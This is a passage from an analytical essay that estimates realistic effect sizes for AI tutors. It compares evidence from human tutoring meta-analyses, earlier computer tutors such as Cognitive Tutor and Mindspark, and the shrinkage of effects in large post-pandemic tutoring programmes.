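The doubling in the third row comes from Matthew Kraft, who found in 2020 that education programmes in general have about twice as large an effect on narrow tests as on broad ones. The fourth row is arguably the fairest comparison with the 2024 average, since Nickow's team studied tutoring that students received in addition to class. Its figure is 0.10 SD below that average.

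The 1982 ratio is also rough. It compares studies that used narrow tests with other studies that used standardised ones, and the two sets may have differed in length or subject. Most of the tutors were children, so the ratio might not hold for trained undergraduates.

Mastery learning, the other half of Bloom's effect, shrinks even more on broad tests. In the 1990 meta-analysis that Nintil describes, it raised scores by about 0.5 SD on tests written by teachers or experimenters but by only 0.08 SD on standardised tests. Reducing von Hippel's 1.1 SD by the same ratio leaves about 0.18 SD. Tutoring and mastery learning together would then add up to about 0.47 SD on a broad test, which would still be an excellent result. In 1987 Robert Slavin, a prominent critic of the mastery-learning research, reviewed the studies he considered best and found essentially no effect on standardised tests. On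 his reading, the total would be close to 0.29 SD.

Bloom replied to Slavin that he preferred tests written by teachers or experimenters, because they cover exactly what the teacher meant to teach. That makes sense for a teacher who wants every student to understand probability before starting the next unit, but not for a district forecasting its state maths scores.

### Would the effect hold up again?

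Nobody has replicated the two-sigma effect. Von Hippel reports that none of the 96 trials in the 2020 working paper by Nickow and colleagues reached it. However, Nickow and colleagues left out Anania's and Burke's experiments because the tutoring replaced class, and their rules would also have excluded any faithful replication. The results therefore show that ordinary tutoring programmes don't produce two sigma, but not what would happen if someone repeated the original experiments.

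The experiments were small, with a couple of hundred students in total by No More Marking's count, but chance is unlikely to explain the results. With 30 students in each group, for example, an estimate of 2 SD would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.6 SD, and all six experiments came out close to 2. The effect was probably real for those students on that test, which they took straight after the course. The experiments didn't measure how much they remembered a year later.

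In education research, small studies report larger effects than large ones, and published studies report larger effects than unpublished ones. Nintil cites a 2016 analysis by Cheung and Slavin in which studies with under 100 students had an average effect of 0.38 SD, and studies with over 2,000 had an average of 0.11 SD. Published studies averaged 0.30 SD and unpublished ones 0.16 SD. Famous studies are selected further, because people remember the largest effect. A forecaster who starts from the most famous study in a field is therefore likely to start too high.

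The tutoring trials hold up fairly well against these concerns. In the 2020 working paper, trials with more than 400 students had an average effect of about 0.25 SD, and effects did not keep falling beyond that size. Unpublished papers reported slightly larger effects than published ones, the opposite of what publication bias would produce. That is only weak evidence against publication bias, because nearly all the trials in the sample eventually reached a journal.

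The best evidence that tutoring can work more than once comes from Chicago. Between 2008 and 2012, Carolyn Heinrich and colleagues studied private tutoring that four large districts bought for disadvantaged students. The districts paid $1,100 to $2,000 per student, but students averaged only half an hour a week with a tutor, often in groups. The tutoring had a positive effect only in Chicago, where the effect was just 0.06 SD.

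Some of Chicago's most disadvantaged high schools then brought in Saga Education, a non-profit with a much more intensive programme. Saga trained its tutors for 100 hours before the school year. Each tutor taught two students at a time for about 45 minutes a day, as part of the school timetable. Sessions opened with warm-up problems, moved on to work suited to each student and ended with a short quiz. The programme cost $3,500 to $4,300 per student per year.

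Jonathan Guryan and colleagues tested Saga's programme in two randomised trials, each with more than 2,600 students. They reported in 2023 that tutoring raised participants' maths scores by 0.18 SD in the first trial and 0.40 SD in the second. The effect more than doubled in the second trial, although effects usually shrink when researchers repeat a promising study. The average effect across all students offered tutoring was smaller, because many of them didn't take it up.

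The same organisation ran the programme in the same city both times, so the second trial doesn't show that a new provider could do as well. It does make it hard to dismiss tutoring's effects as a fluke of small studies. But even with thousands of students and an established provider, the results varied enough that a forecast of 0.29 SD would have been about 0.11 SD too high for the first trial and 0.11 SD too low for the second.

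### How tutoring compares with other programmes

An effect of 0.29 SD is far below two sigma, but it is large compared with those of other education programmes. Kraft's 2020 review covered 747 randomised trials and found a median effect of 0.10 SD. He argued that Bloom's claim had helped give researchers unrealistic expectations. Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis (2019) looked at 141 large trials, mostly of programmes that had seemed promising enough to test, and found an average effect of 0.06 SD. Nintil explains that many of those trials were too imprecise to show whether the programme was useful.

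Tutoring's average effect is about three times Kraft's median and nearly five times the average in the large trials. The second comparison is a little unfair because the tutoring average includes many small trials. The effect in tutoring trials with more than 400 students is still about four times the large-trial average, although that figure comes from the working paper, which had looser rules about tests.

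Some researchers worry that criticism of Bloom hides this advantage. One of them, Matthew Steinberg, agrees in Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring* that two sigma is a vast overstatement, but he objects to Hess's suggestion that many other strategies are just as powerful. He puts the effect of smaller classes at 0.13 to 0.20 SD, of summer school at 0.08 to 0.09 SD and of a longer school day or year at 0.05 SD. Steinberg has an interest in the answer because he works for Accelerate, an organisation that aims to expand tutoring. But the American Institute for Boys and Men, which has also reviewed the research, calls tutoring one of the few interventions with large, replicable effects.

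Steinberg and Hess disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both accept that tutoring helps and that modern estimates are far below Bloom's. Hess complains that the people who spend the money haven't heard of these estimates. When some academics told him that everyone already knew about the 2020 meta-analysis, he replied that few, if any, education leaders or policymakers had read it.

Slavin warned in the 1980s that the two-sigma figure could lead researchers to "belittle" real effects of 0.2 to 0.5 SD. He calculated that a programme that reliably added 0.33 SD each year could close the typical gap between lower-class and middle-class children in three years. The same risk applies to AI tutors. A product that added 0.2 SD at low cost would fall 90% short of Khan's promise but still do better than most things schools try.

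### Adjusting the base rate to the product

The average of 0.29 SD comes mostly from studies of young children learning to read. In the 2020 sample, nearly 80% of the studies included reading or other literacy teaching, almost half involved first-graders, and only 7% involved students in sixth grade or above. AI tutors often serve older students. Saga's trials are a closer match for a high-school maths product than the overall average, although there are only two of them.

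EdCentral's summary of the published article shows how the effect varies:

| Feature of the programme | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 0.41 |
| First grade | 0.38 |
| Teachers as tutors | 0.39 |
| Paraprofessionals as tutors, such as trained school staff | 0.30 |
| Volunteers or parents as tutors | 0.17 |
| One student per tutor | 0.32 |
| Small groups | 0.26 |
| During school | 0.31 |
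| After school | 0.21 |

A forecaster can use these figures to move the starting point up or down but shouldn't add the differences together, because the features overlap. Parents nearly always tutor at home after school, so subtracting once for parents and again for after-school hours would count part of the same shortfall twice. Researchers also didn't assign these features at random. Teachers may look better than other tutors partly because much of their tutoring was in first grade, where effects are larger anyway.

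It is also unclear which kind of human tutor an AI tutor most resembles. It may be as good at mathematics as a teacher, but a student using it at home can stop at any time, and no adult expects them to attend. A starting point of 0.2 SD is more sensible than 0.29 for a product students use alone in the evening, but 0.29 or 0.3 SD is reasonable if a school timetables the sessions with an adult in the room.

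The after-school figure already includes some of the effect of low use. Nickow and colleagues think after-school and parent programmes do worse partly because it is harder to make sure that the tutoring happens, and they think the effects on students who received it would be substantially higher. A forecaster who starts from 0.2 SD should therefore make a smaller deduction for low use later.

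## Using the record of earlier computer tutors

Human tutoring gives a forecaster a base rate of about 0.29 SD on independent tests. But an AI tutor is software, and schools have used tutoring software for decades. *Cognitive Computer Tutors: Solving the Two-Sigma Problem*, published in 2001 by Albert Corbett of Carnegie Mellon University, made the two-sigma promise for such software. Other researchers later ran large trials of the kind of program he described, so we can check that claim.

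### How a computer tutor works

In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn describes a computer tutor as having two loops. The outer loop runs once per problem and chooses what the student should work on next. The inner loop runs once per step within a problem, giving feedback and hints and updating an estimate of what the student knows. Simpler programs have only the outer loop, so they respond only to the final answer.

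A student solving 3x + 5 = 20 might forget to subtract 5 from the right-hand side and write 3x = 20. An answer-based tutor marks the work wrong only when the student enters 6.67. A step-based tutor flags the mistake as soon as the student writes 3x = 20. A substep-based tutor works in finer detail. In an example from VanLehn (2012), the tutor asks about the reasoning behind an equation the student has entered.

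The software needs a model of the skill to check a student's steps. The best-known example is Cognitive Tutor, which grew out of psychological research at Carnegie Mellon and is now a product of the company Carnegie Learning. Its designers broke algebra into small if-then rules, such as "if the unknown is multiplied by 3, divide both sides by 3". *Intelligent Tutoring Goes to School in the Big City* (Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) describes an early version that had more than 500 users in three Pittsburgh high schools.

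Sales and Pane (2018), in *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology*, describe how the software works. Each problem has one or more correct solution paths, and a student who leaves all of them gets an error message about that particular mistake. A student who is stuck can ask for successive hints, the last of which shows the complete solution. The software moves the student on once it estimates that they have mastered a section's skills.

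Letting students move at their own pace matters because they learn at very different speeds. Kulik and Fletcher cite Corbett's finding that the slowest undergraduates took about seven times as long as the fastest to learn parts of the programming language LISP. A class that moves at one speed will bore some of those students and go too fast for others.

Evidence that hints improve learning is limited. Sales and Pane describe an experiment that randomly assigned students to different versions of Cognitive Tutor. Students who could ask for hints finished the lesson faster, but the researchers couldn't detect any effect on learning. In another study, asking for either of the first two hints on a problem seemed to hurt later performance on average, while asking for the last hint, which gave the full solution, seemed to help. That study is weaker evidence because it didn't randomise access to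 hints.

### Does finer-grained help teach more?

Researchers used to assume that the more closely a tutor interacts with a student, the more the student learns. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, tested this assumption against the experiments. ITS stands for intelligent tutoring systems, software that helps students while they work on a problem. The table compares the common beliefs with the results of his review. The answer-based result comes from the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, and the other figures come from Kulik and Fletcher.

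| Kind of tutoring | Common belief (SD) | Result in VanLehn's review (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| Step-based software | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Substep-based software | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Human tutors | 2.0 | 0.79 |

The comparison groups learned the same content without tutoring, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013). Computer tutors that checked each step had more than twice the effect of those that checked only answers, but human tutors did almost no better than the step-checking programs. VanLehn called this the interaction plateau. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* applies the idea to physics homework. A student who can call a human tutor should learn about as much as one using Andes, a program that checks each step. Both should learn more than a student who works on paper and types the answer into a website.

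If VanLehn is right, tutoring works mainly because students learn of a mistake when they make it and can fix it before going on. A human tutor can do much more than that, but the extra conversation raises scores only a little.

Kulik and Fletcher question VanLehn's figure for substep-based tutors, which was lower than his figure for step-based ones, because many of the substep studies had unusual comparison groups. Some students in those groups read text taken from the tutor's explanations, and others watched recordings of tutoring sessions. When Kulik and Fletcher counted only studies that compared tutors with ordinary teaching, the effects were 0.63 SD for substep-based tutors and 0.60 SD for step-based ones. The plateau remains after this correction, since the finer interaction still added almost nothing.

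In six reports with an unusual comparison group, students using the software scored an average of only 0.18 SD above students who had read or watched its explanations. Much of the benefit of a tutoring dialogue may therefore come from the explanations, which a good textbook could also supply.

The claim that software is as effective as a human tutor is less secure, because VanLehn had few studies of human tutors. In a 2014 review of tutoring software in colleges, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found that students using it scored 0.25 SD below students with human tutors.

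The plateau matters for AI tutors because their main advantage over older software is conversation. Oreopoulos and Low point out that the older programs could display a pre-written hint but couldn't discuss with a student why an answer was wrong. Language models can have that discussion, and they may also understand students well enough to get past the plateau. The older experiments can't rule that out, but they do put the burden on vendors to show that students learn more from a tutor that converses better.

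### Narrow tests and standardised tests

Kulik and Fletcher's meta-analysis covers 50 evaluations of tutoring software that helps students while they work on a problem. The median effect was 0.66 SD, enough to move an average student to the 75th percentile, and students using the software did better in 46 of the 50 evaluations. They conclude that such software beats both simpler programs and human tutors, whose typical effect they put at 0.4 SD.

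The type of test made more difference than anything else they examined:

| Test | Evaluations | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Local (narrow) | 38 | 0.73 |
| Both kinds | 3 | 0.45 |
| Standardised | 9 | 0.13 |

The comparison with human tutors makes the software look more effective than it is, because three-quarters of the evaluations used only narrow tests. On standardised tests, the software's effect was 0.13 SD, less than half of the 0.29 SD that Nickow and colleagues found for human tutoring.

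The table probably exaggerates how much the test alone matters. Most of the evaluations with standardised tests were large studies of school mathematics, while many of those with narrow tests were small and took place in colleges. A fairer comparison gives both tests to the same students, and three studies of Cognitive Tutor did this:

| Study | Narrow test (SD) | Standardised test (SD) |
|---|---|---|
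| Pittsburgh ninth-graders, 1993–94 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Corbett's seventh-graders, 2000–01 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Corbett's eighth-graders, 2001–02 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.22 |

In these three studies, the effect on the standardised test was about a third of the effect on the narrow test, close to the ratio of 0.32 in the 1982 meta-analysis of human tutoring. With so few studies the match may be luck, but a forecaster who has only a result on the developer's own test could reasonably divide it by three.

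Kulik and Fletcher don't regard the standardised-test result as the true one. They argue that Cognitive Tutor teaches students to solve problems, whereas multiple-choice tests mostly reward recognising the right answer. On this view, the software taught what it was meant to teach and did no harm elsewhere. That is a fair defence of the software, but it doesn't help a district forecast state exam results.

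The type of test also explains why earlier reviews of Cognitive Tutor reached different estimates. A 1997 review by Corbett and two colleagues relied on narrow tests and put the effect at 1 SD, while a 2009 review by Slavin and colleagues relied on standardised tests and found 0.12 SD.

Two evaluations in the meta-analysis came close to two sigma or exceeded it. The US Navy tested the Digital Tutor, a program that trains information technology technicians, against its normal classroom course. The effect was 1.97 SD in the first evaluation and 3.18 SD in the second, and the Digital Tutor course took less than half as long as the classroom one. The tests included a four-hour written exam and an oral exam by a review board. Nintil thinks the best software can reach two sigma, based on results like these.

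The Digital Tutor shows that software can produce very large gains, but it is a poor guide to what a school should expect. Its two evaluations had 40 and 24 participants, all adults training for a specific job, and the tests covered that job. Fletcher led both evaluations and co-wrote the meta-analysis. The other 48 evaluations contain no result above 1.23 SD.

### Cognitive Tutor in 147 schools

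The most thorough test of Corbett's claim was a randomised trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, which John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran between 2007 and 2010. The trial included 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states, with about 25,500 students (Israni, Pane and Sales, 2018, *Mastery Learning in Practice*). The researchers matched similar schools, then chose by lottery which would adopt the curriculum.

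Students in those schools were supposed to spend two days a week on the software and three in ordinary lessons with Carnegie Learning's textbook. Teachers received four days of training. The other schools kept their existing algebra courses. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students in the second year. Both groups took a standardised algebra test. The trial therefore measured the effect of changing the whole course, including the textbook and lessons.

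Kulik and Fletcher estimate the effect at −0.06 SD in the first year, which was not significant, and 0.20 SD in the second. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary from the trial's funder, reports that the second-year gain in high schools would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The estimate for middle schools that year was similar but not significant, possibly because fewer students took part.

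Even the second-year result is borderline. The researchers estimated separate effects for two kinds of school in two years, and only one of the four was significant. Testing more effects makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016) adjusted for this, and the high-school result was no longer significant. In a May 2026 review, *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale*, the Clearinghouse gave the trial its top rating for quality but again listed neither year's result as significant.

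Israni and colleagues checked the computer logs from 18 of the high schools and found that students used the software less in the second year, so greater use does not explain that year's better results. Median time on the software fell from 33 hours to 24, and the median number of problems completed fell by about a quarter. Teachers and schools also followed the designers' plan less closely in the second year. More students worked on topics out of order, and more moved on before mastering a section.

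Skipping mastery doesn't seem to have caused the improvement. Israni and colleagues estimate that teachers lowered students' scores by moving them on early. Teachers may instead have become better at running the new course. An older study that Kulik and Fletcher describe supports this explanation. A geometry tutor raised scores by 0.96 SD in the class of a teacher who had used such software before, but lowered them by 0.23 SD with two teachers new to it. The new teachers marked papers while their students worked at the computers. The experienced teacher walked round the room, helping students who were stuck and giving others harder questions.

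That study involved only three teachers, and RAND's trial couldn't separate the effect of the software from that of the teaching around it. But a district should not count on any gain in the first year. Kulik and Fletcher's average of 0.13 SD includes only the second year of RAND's trial, because they left out results from programmes that schools had not yet learned to run well.

We can now score the 2001 claim. In the experiment that Kulik and Fletcher list for Corbett's paper, 40 college students spent about 12 hours learning LISP. The effect on a narrow test was 1.00 SD, half of two sigma. Dividing it by three would have given a forecast of about 0.33 SD for a standardised test. That forecast would have been much closer than two sigma to the results of the largest trial, but still too high, since the trial found no gain in one year and 0.20 SD in the next.

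### Mindspark and weak alternatives

A trial in Delhi gave a much better result. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in *Disrupting Education?*, studied an after-school programme built around Mindspark, software that adapts to each student's level. They used a lottery to give some middle-school students free places. After four and a half months, the winners scored 0.37 SD higher in maths and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than the losers. These are the effects of being offered a place. The researchers estimate that a student who attended for 90 days would gain 0.6 SD in maths.

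That is nearly twice the best result in RAND's trial, in about half the time. Mindspark may be better software, but the students' alternative was also much worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Muralidharan and colleagues (2016) reported that students were already several grade levels behind and fell further behind with every grade. A seventh-grader who can't do fourth-grade arithmetic learns little from a lesson on seventh-grade algebra, but can learn a great deal from software that starts with fourth-grade arithmetic.

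Any effect size depends on how much the untreated students learn. RAND's American control group had a full year of algebra lessons, and the software's effect was measured against those lessons. The Delhi programme also added hours of teaching after school, while in the American trial the software took up part of the normal algebra course. The Delhi effect of 0.37 SD therefore includes the benefit of extra study time.

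When the alternative to a programme is weak, multiples such as "twice as fast" are inflated even more than effect sizes. Muralidharan and colleagues found that weaker and stronger students gained about the same amount from the programme, but that the gain was much larger for weaker students relative to what they would have learned without it. An extra 0.37 SD means learning 1.9 times as fast for a student who would otherwise have gained 0.40 SD, but 4.7 times as fast for one who would have gained only 0.10 SD. A vendor could quote the 4.7 figure to a school whose students would have gained about 0.40 SD anyway.

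A forecaster should therefore ask what students will do if they don't get the AI tutor. RAND's trial is the better guide if they will have a competent teacher and lessons at the right level, while Mindspark is more relevant if the lessons will be far too hard for them. But Mindspark is a single, unusually successful programme in a group of countries where the median education programme has an effect of 0.10 SD.

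### Choosing between the two base rates

Oreopoulos and Low give a typical range of 0.05 to 0.20 SD for mathematics practice software in general. They rely partly on *Upgrading Education with Technology* (Escueta, Nickow and colleagues, 2020), which reviews randomised trials and other strong studies of education technology. Kulik and Fletcher's average of 0.13 SD on standardised tests falls in the middle of that range.

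A forecaster has two starting points, 0.29 SD from human tutoring and about 0.13 SD from software. Promoters of AI tutors prefer the comparison with human tutors, which has some merit because a language model can answer a question in the student's own words and try a new explanation when the first one fails. If human tutoring works because of those abilities, an AI tutor should do better than the older software.

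The case for the software base rate is that students get help from most AI tutors as they did from the older programs, through a screen they can ignore. A human tutor turns up at an agreed time, notices when a student has stopped trying and usually starts the conversation. VanLehn's plateau also supports using the software base rate. If conversation adds little to step-by-step feedback, human tutors may owe their advantage on standardised tests to something else, such as the presence of an adult who expects the student to work.

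Most of the human tutoring trials also involved young children learning to read, while most of the software trials involved older students learning maths. These differences in age and subject may explain some of the gap between 0.29 and 0.13 SD, but probably not all of it, because Saga's human tutors raised high-school maths scores by 0.18 and 0.40 SD among students who took part.

A simple average of the two records is a reasonable start, because neither fits well enough to use by itself. For a product that students use alone in the evening, the low end of the software range is the better choice, because software tends to work best where schools set aside time for it.

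| How students will use the AI tutor | Human tutoring only (SD) | Software only (SD) | Average (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In timetabled sessions with an adult present | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Alone in the evening | 0.20 | 0.05 | about 0.12 |

The equal weights are a judgement. A forecaster might give human tutoring more weight if the AI tutor starts conversations itself and alerts a teacher when a student is stuck. A product that mostly sets exercises and has a chat window alongside is closer to the older software.

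The choice between base rates of 0.29 and 0.13 SD hardly matters for judging a claim of two sigma, which is about seven times the higher rate and fifteen times the lower one. It matters much more to a district deciding what to buy. An effect of 0.29 SD would move an average student to the 61st percentile, and 0.13 SD only to the 55th. If a competing programme reliably adds 0.2 SD at the same price, the tutor looks better under the higher base rate and worse under the lower one.

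A forecaster who starts from the software figure should also make smaller deductions later for scale and low use than one who starts from human tutoring. The software figure draws heavily on ordinary schools, where some students barely used the program, so it already reflects part of what happens when a product leaves the laboratory.

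## Discounting for the move from small trials to large programmes

The base rate of 0.29 SD for human tutoring comes mostly from small and medium-sized trials, often with researchers closely involved, but a district or a software company has to plan for thousands of students. After the pandemic, American schools spent an estimated $3 billion or more of federal relief money on tutoring. As Barnum (2026) recalls in *High-dosage tutoring was supposed to transform learning. What happened?*, research summaries had suggested that regular tutoring in school could lift an average student to the 65th percentile. In several of the largest programmes researchers have since evaluated, the effect was below 0.1 SD, which would lift that student to the 54th percentile at most.

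### How the effect changes with size

*What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) provides the best evidence on the scale discount. Kraft and Falken had urged schools to expand tutoring, so they had no obvious reason to look for a disappointing answer. The figures below come from the October 2024 working paper. The *Review of Educational Research* published a journal version under the same title in June 2026.

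Kraft and colleagues searched seven databases and two series of working papers, and checked the reference lists of 45 earlier reviews. From more than 14,000 search results, they read 1,347 studies in full and kept 265 randomised trials. (The abstract of an earlier version has 282, but its text also has 265.) Each trial had to test a human tutor, other than a parent, who taught reading or maths to no more than eight school-age students at a time in a relatively rich country. Where possible, the researchers used the effect of being assigned to tutoring. They measured a programme's size by the number of students assigned to tutoring.

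| Students assigned to tutoring | All trials (SD) | US trials, standardised tests only (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| All sizes | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Including only American trials with standardised tests lowers the overall average from 0.42 to just 0.35 SD. Most of the fall from 0.42 to 0.16 is therefore associated with programme size. The 0.29 SD estimate already excludes the developers' own tests, so a forecaster who starts from it should calculate the discount for scale from 0.35 rather than 0.42.

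The estimate for the largest programmes is very uncertain. Only nine of the 265 trials assigned 1,000 or more students to tutoring, and the 0.16 SD estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.46. The 0.21 SD estimate for programmes of 400 to 999 students is much more precise, with an interval of about 0.14 to 0.29. But the largest programmes matter most, because if districts tutored 28% of their students, as those with intensive tutoring do on average, about three-quarters of American public-school students would live in districts with programmes of at least 1,000.

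### What happened in large programmes

Because there were so few large trials, Kraft and colleagues also looked at studies that compared tutored students with similar untutored ones without assigning tutoring at random. Before the pandemic, most of these studies covered federally funded after-school tutoring, and many found effects of 0.10 SD or less. One was Heinrich and colleagues' study of four districts, which found a gain of 0.06 SD in Chicago and none elsewhere. Programme size may not explain these results, since attendance was poor, tutoring groups were large and tutors often changed between sessions.

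The programmes that schools set up after the pandemic are closer to what a district would buy today:

| Programme | Effect on maths (SD) | Effect on reading or English (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Four US districts, 2021–22 | Below 0.04 | – |
| Eight US districts, 2022–23 | 0.03, not significant | 0.07, not significant |
| Nashville, up to spring 2023 | None | 0.09 |
| UK National Tutoring Programme, ages 7 to 11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
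| UK National Tutoring Programme, ages 14 to 16 | None | None |
| Victoria, Australia | Not significant | Not significant |

Nashville's result is the hardest to explain away. The district avoided two of the usual problems by hiring its own teachers as tutors and getting students to attend often. The programme grew to more than 4,000 students over two and a half years. Kraft, Edwards and Cannata evaluated it and found no gain in maths.

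*About tutoring* (Pedro, 2026) reports that Huffaker and colleagues found no positive effects in a more recent experiment with a large online tutoring programme. However, Kraft and colleagues list several post-pandemic trials, including a large trial of online tutoring for young readers, with effects close to their own estimates of 0.16 to 0.21 SD.

The most informative study of tutoring at scale is the Personalized Learning Initiative, a randomised trial by the University of Chicago Education Lab and the research organisation MDRC. *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) gives its results for 2023–24 from eight partners, including Chicago, Miami and the state of New Mexico. The trial included 16,435 students. The Hechinger Report puts the number above 20,000, apparently because it counts some untutored students twice.

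The partners tested two kinds of tutoring. The standard version cost about $2,000 per student, and a tutor usually taught four students at a time. The cheaper version cost about $1,200 per student. In that version, a tutor typically had eight students, and at most sites students did some of the work on software.

| | Standard version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of assignment (SD) | 0.046 | 0.065 |
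| Effect on participants (SD) | 0.055 | 0.085 |
| Students who attended at least once | 86% | 79% |
| Average hours per participant | 17 | 13 |

Little of the shortfall comes from students refusing to take part, because most attended at least one session, but they didn't attend many. Participants in the earlier trials of Saga's tutoring, which Bhatt and colleagues use as their benchmark, received between 34 and 82 hours. According to Education Week (2025), the research supports tutoring with at least three sessions a week and about 50 hours in a semester.

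Bhatt and colleagues conclude that an hour of tutoring worked about as well as before but that schools provided too few hours. A rough calculation supports them. If effects grew in proportion to time, 34 to 82 hours of the standard version would produce 0.11 to 0.26 SD, up from 0.055 SD for 17 hours, and the cheaper version would produce 0.22 to 0.52 SD. The benchmark trials of Saga's standard programme averaged 0.26 SD.

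That calculation assumes that the fiftieth hour helps as much as the first. It also relies on comparing places that chose their own hours and differed in other ways. In the meta-analysis by Kraft and colleagues, effects didn't rise with planned hours. Programmes with 60 hours or more had the smallest average effect, 0.26 SD, possibly because the most intensive programmes served students with the greatest difficulties. Results from four small trials that assigned hours at random mostly favoured more tutoring. More hours would therefore probably help, but a district shouldn't expect tripling the hours to triple the gain.

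### When the control group gets help too

Suppose tutoring adds 0.20 SD for students who would otherwise get no extra help. If the untutored students spend the same period in a maths lab that adds 0.12 SD, the measured effect falls to 0.08 SD, even though the tutored students learned as much as before. If both groups attend the lab and one is also tutored, the effect may stay near 0.20 SD, but it will shrink if the lab and the tutor correct the same weaknesses.

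After the pandemic, many untutored students got extra help, whereas the control group in many of the older trials got nothing extra. In the Chicago-led trial, over 80% of the school coordinators who answered a survey said that more than three-quarters of their students had access to learning software. The Hechinger Report also says that schools gave both tutored and untutored students extra periods for review and practice.

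Bhatt and colleagues suggest that tutoring could have a larger effect once federal relief money runs out and this help disappears. However, the increase may be small, because they cite an estimate that each $1,000 of relief money per student raised scores by 0.002 to 0.007 SD. The $190 billion programme came to roughly $3,800 per public-school student, which implies a gain of less than 0.03 SD. Unless the help in these schools was much better than what the money bought elsewhere, it can't account for most of the gap between 0.05 and 0.29 SD.

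Tutoring can also help untutored classmates, who are the control group when a trial randomises students within a school. *Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few*, a Danish study that randomised 81 whole schools instead, reports that children who never had a tutor gained at least 0.19 SD in decoding, the skill of turning letters into sounds. Perhaps teachers had more time for them, or the tutored children disrupted lessons less. A trial that compared classmates would have missed that benefit and understated what tutoring did for the school. This is one trial with kindergartners, so it doesn't justify adding 0.19 SD to other results, but it is a reason to prefer trials that randomise whole schools.

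### Why larger programmes have smaller effects

Kraft and colleagues consider several explanations. One is selective reporting, including publication bias, which affects small trials most. The usual check is to plot each trial's effect against its precision. Small trials should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, and a gap on the low side suggests that some are missing. The researchers found no such gap, and no suspicious number of small trials with results just inside the threshold for statistical significance.

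Trials in peer-reviewed journals had an average effect of 0.45 SD, compared with 0.22 SD for other reports. Publication may not be the reason for the difference, because the other reports tend to be more recent and recent trials have smaller effects. Within each group, larger trials also had smaller effects, so selective reporting could explain part of the discount but probably not all of it.

Researchers typically calculate effect sizes by dividing the gain in points by the spread of scores, which could also exaggerate the results of small programmes. Nearly nine in ten trials targeted low-performing students, whose scores vary less than those of all students. If small programmes select students from a narrower range of scores than large ones do, their effects will look larger for the same gain in points.

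Small programmes may report larger effects partly because their students' scores vary less, which makes the same gain in points a larger number of standard deviations. Kraft and colleagues think this is likely but couldn't measure it. It seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because for the same gain to be 0.44 SD in small programmes and 0.16 SD in large ones, scores in the small programmes would have to be only about a third as spread out as in the large ones. A forecaster can avoid the problem by dividing the gain in points by the standard deviation for the whole state or country.

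Larger programmes also offer somewhat different tutoring. About 49% of programmes with fewer than 100 students taught them one at a time, compared with 39% of those with 400 or more. Planned tutoring averaged 27 hours in the largest programmes and 30 to 39 hours in the others. When the researchers adjusted for features like these, and for age, subject and type of test, the link between programme size and effect weakened by about 30%.

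Tutoring programmes that kept all the recommended features lost less of their effect as they grew. Those features were at least three in-person sessions a week during school, at least 15 hours in total, a set curriculum and no more than three students per tutor. In recent American trials of such programmes, the average effect on standardised tests was 0.36 SD with fewer than 100 students and 0.39 SD with 400 to 999. However, the 0.39 SD figure rests on only 16 estimates, and just one programme with 1,000 or more students had all the features. Group size seems to matter less than the full set of features, since the cheaper version in the Chicago-led trial did at least as well as the standard one.

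As programmes expand, they may also reach students who benefit less. Students in programmes with fewer than 100 places were more likely to be poor, to be learning English or to receive special education. English learners made up 31% of students in the small programmes and 17% in the larger ones. Some earlier studies found that tutoring helps low-performing students and those from poor families most. If that is true in general, the average effect will fall as a programme admits more students, even if the quality of tutoring stays the same. The meta-analysis has no results for individual students, so the researchers couldn't test this directly.

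Finally, schools may run large programmes less well. The meta-analysis can't settle this either, because most trials recorded planned hours, not the hours students received. Other evidence suggests that delivery suffers at scale. In the post-pandemic study of eight districts, most programmes reached fewer students, and for less time, than leaders had intended, and the few tutoring programmes that raised scores were small. *The Dosage Dilemma* (2026) reports that tutoring participation rarely reaches the level schools want.

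Monica Bhatt told The Hechinger Report that the problem was "the logistics of getting it delivered". Schools had to change timetables, find rooms, and hire and train tutors. Tutors may also get worse as programmes grow, but this is less certain. If a programme can't tell good applicants from weak ones, hiring more tutors needn't lower their average quality.

### Which causes also affect software

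An AI tutor removes the need to hire and train tutors, but schools still have to schedule time for it and persuade students to use it.

| Cause of the scale discount | Would it affect an AI tutor? |
|---|---|
| Selective reporting | Yes. Vendors and researchers can leave out weak results for software too. |
| Narrow samples | Yes, if the trial recruits only struggling students and divides by the standard deviation of their scores. |
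| Larger groups | Mostly no. Every student has a tutor, although one adult may have to supervise more students. |
| Fewer hours | Yes. Schools still have to find time in the timetable. |
| Students who gain less | Possibly. In the Mindspark trial, however, weaker and stronger students gained about the same amount. |
| Hiring and training tutors | No. |
| Attendance and support from teachers | Yes. Teachers also have to learn how to run lessons with the software. |

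Only the problems of hiring tutors and enlarging groups are mainly about people. The rest could also shrink the effect of an AI tutor, even though every student gets the same program. In RAND's trial, schools received the same Cognitive Tutor software in both years but saw no gain in the first.

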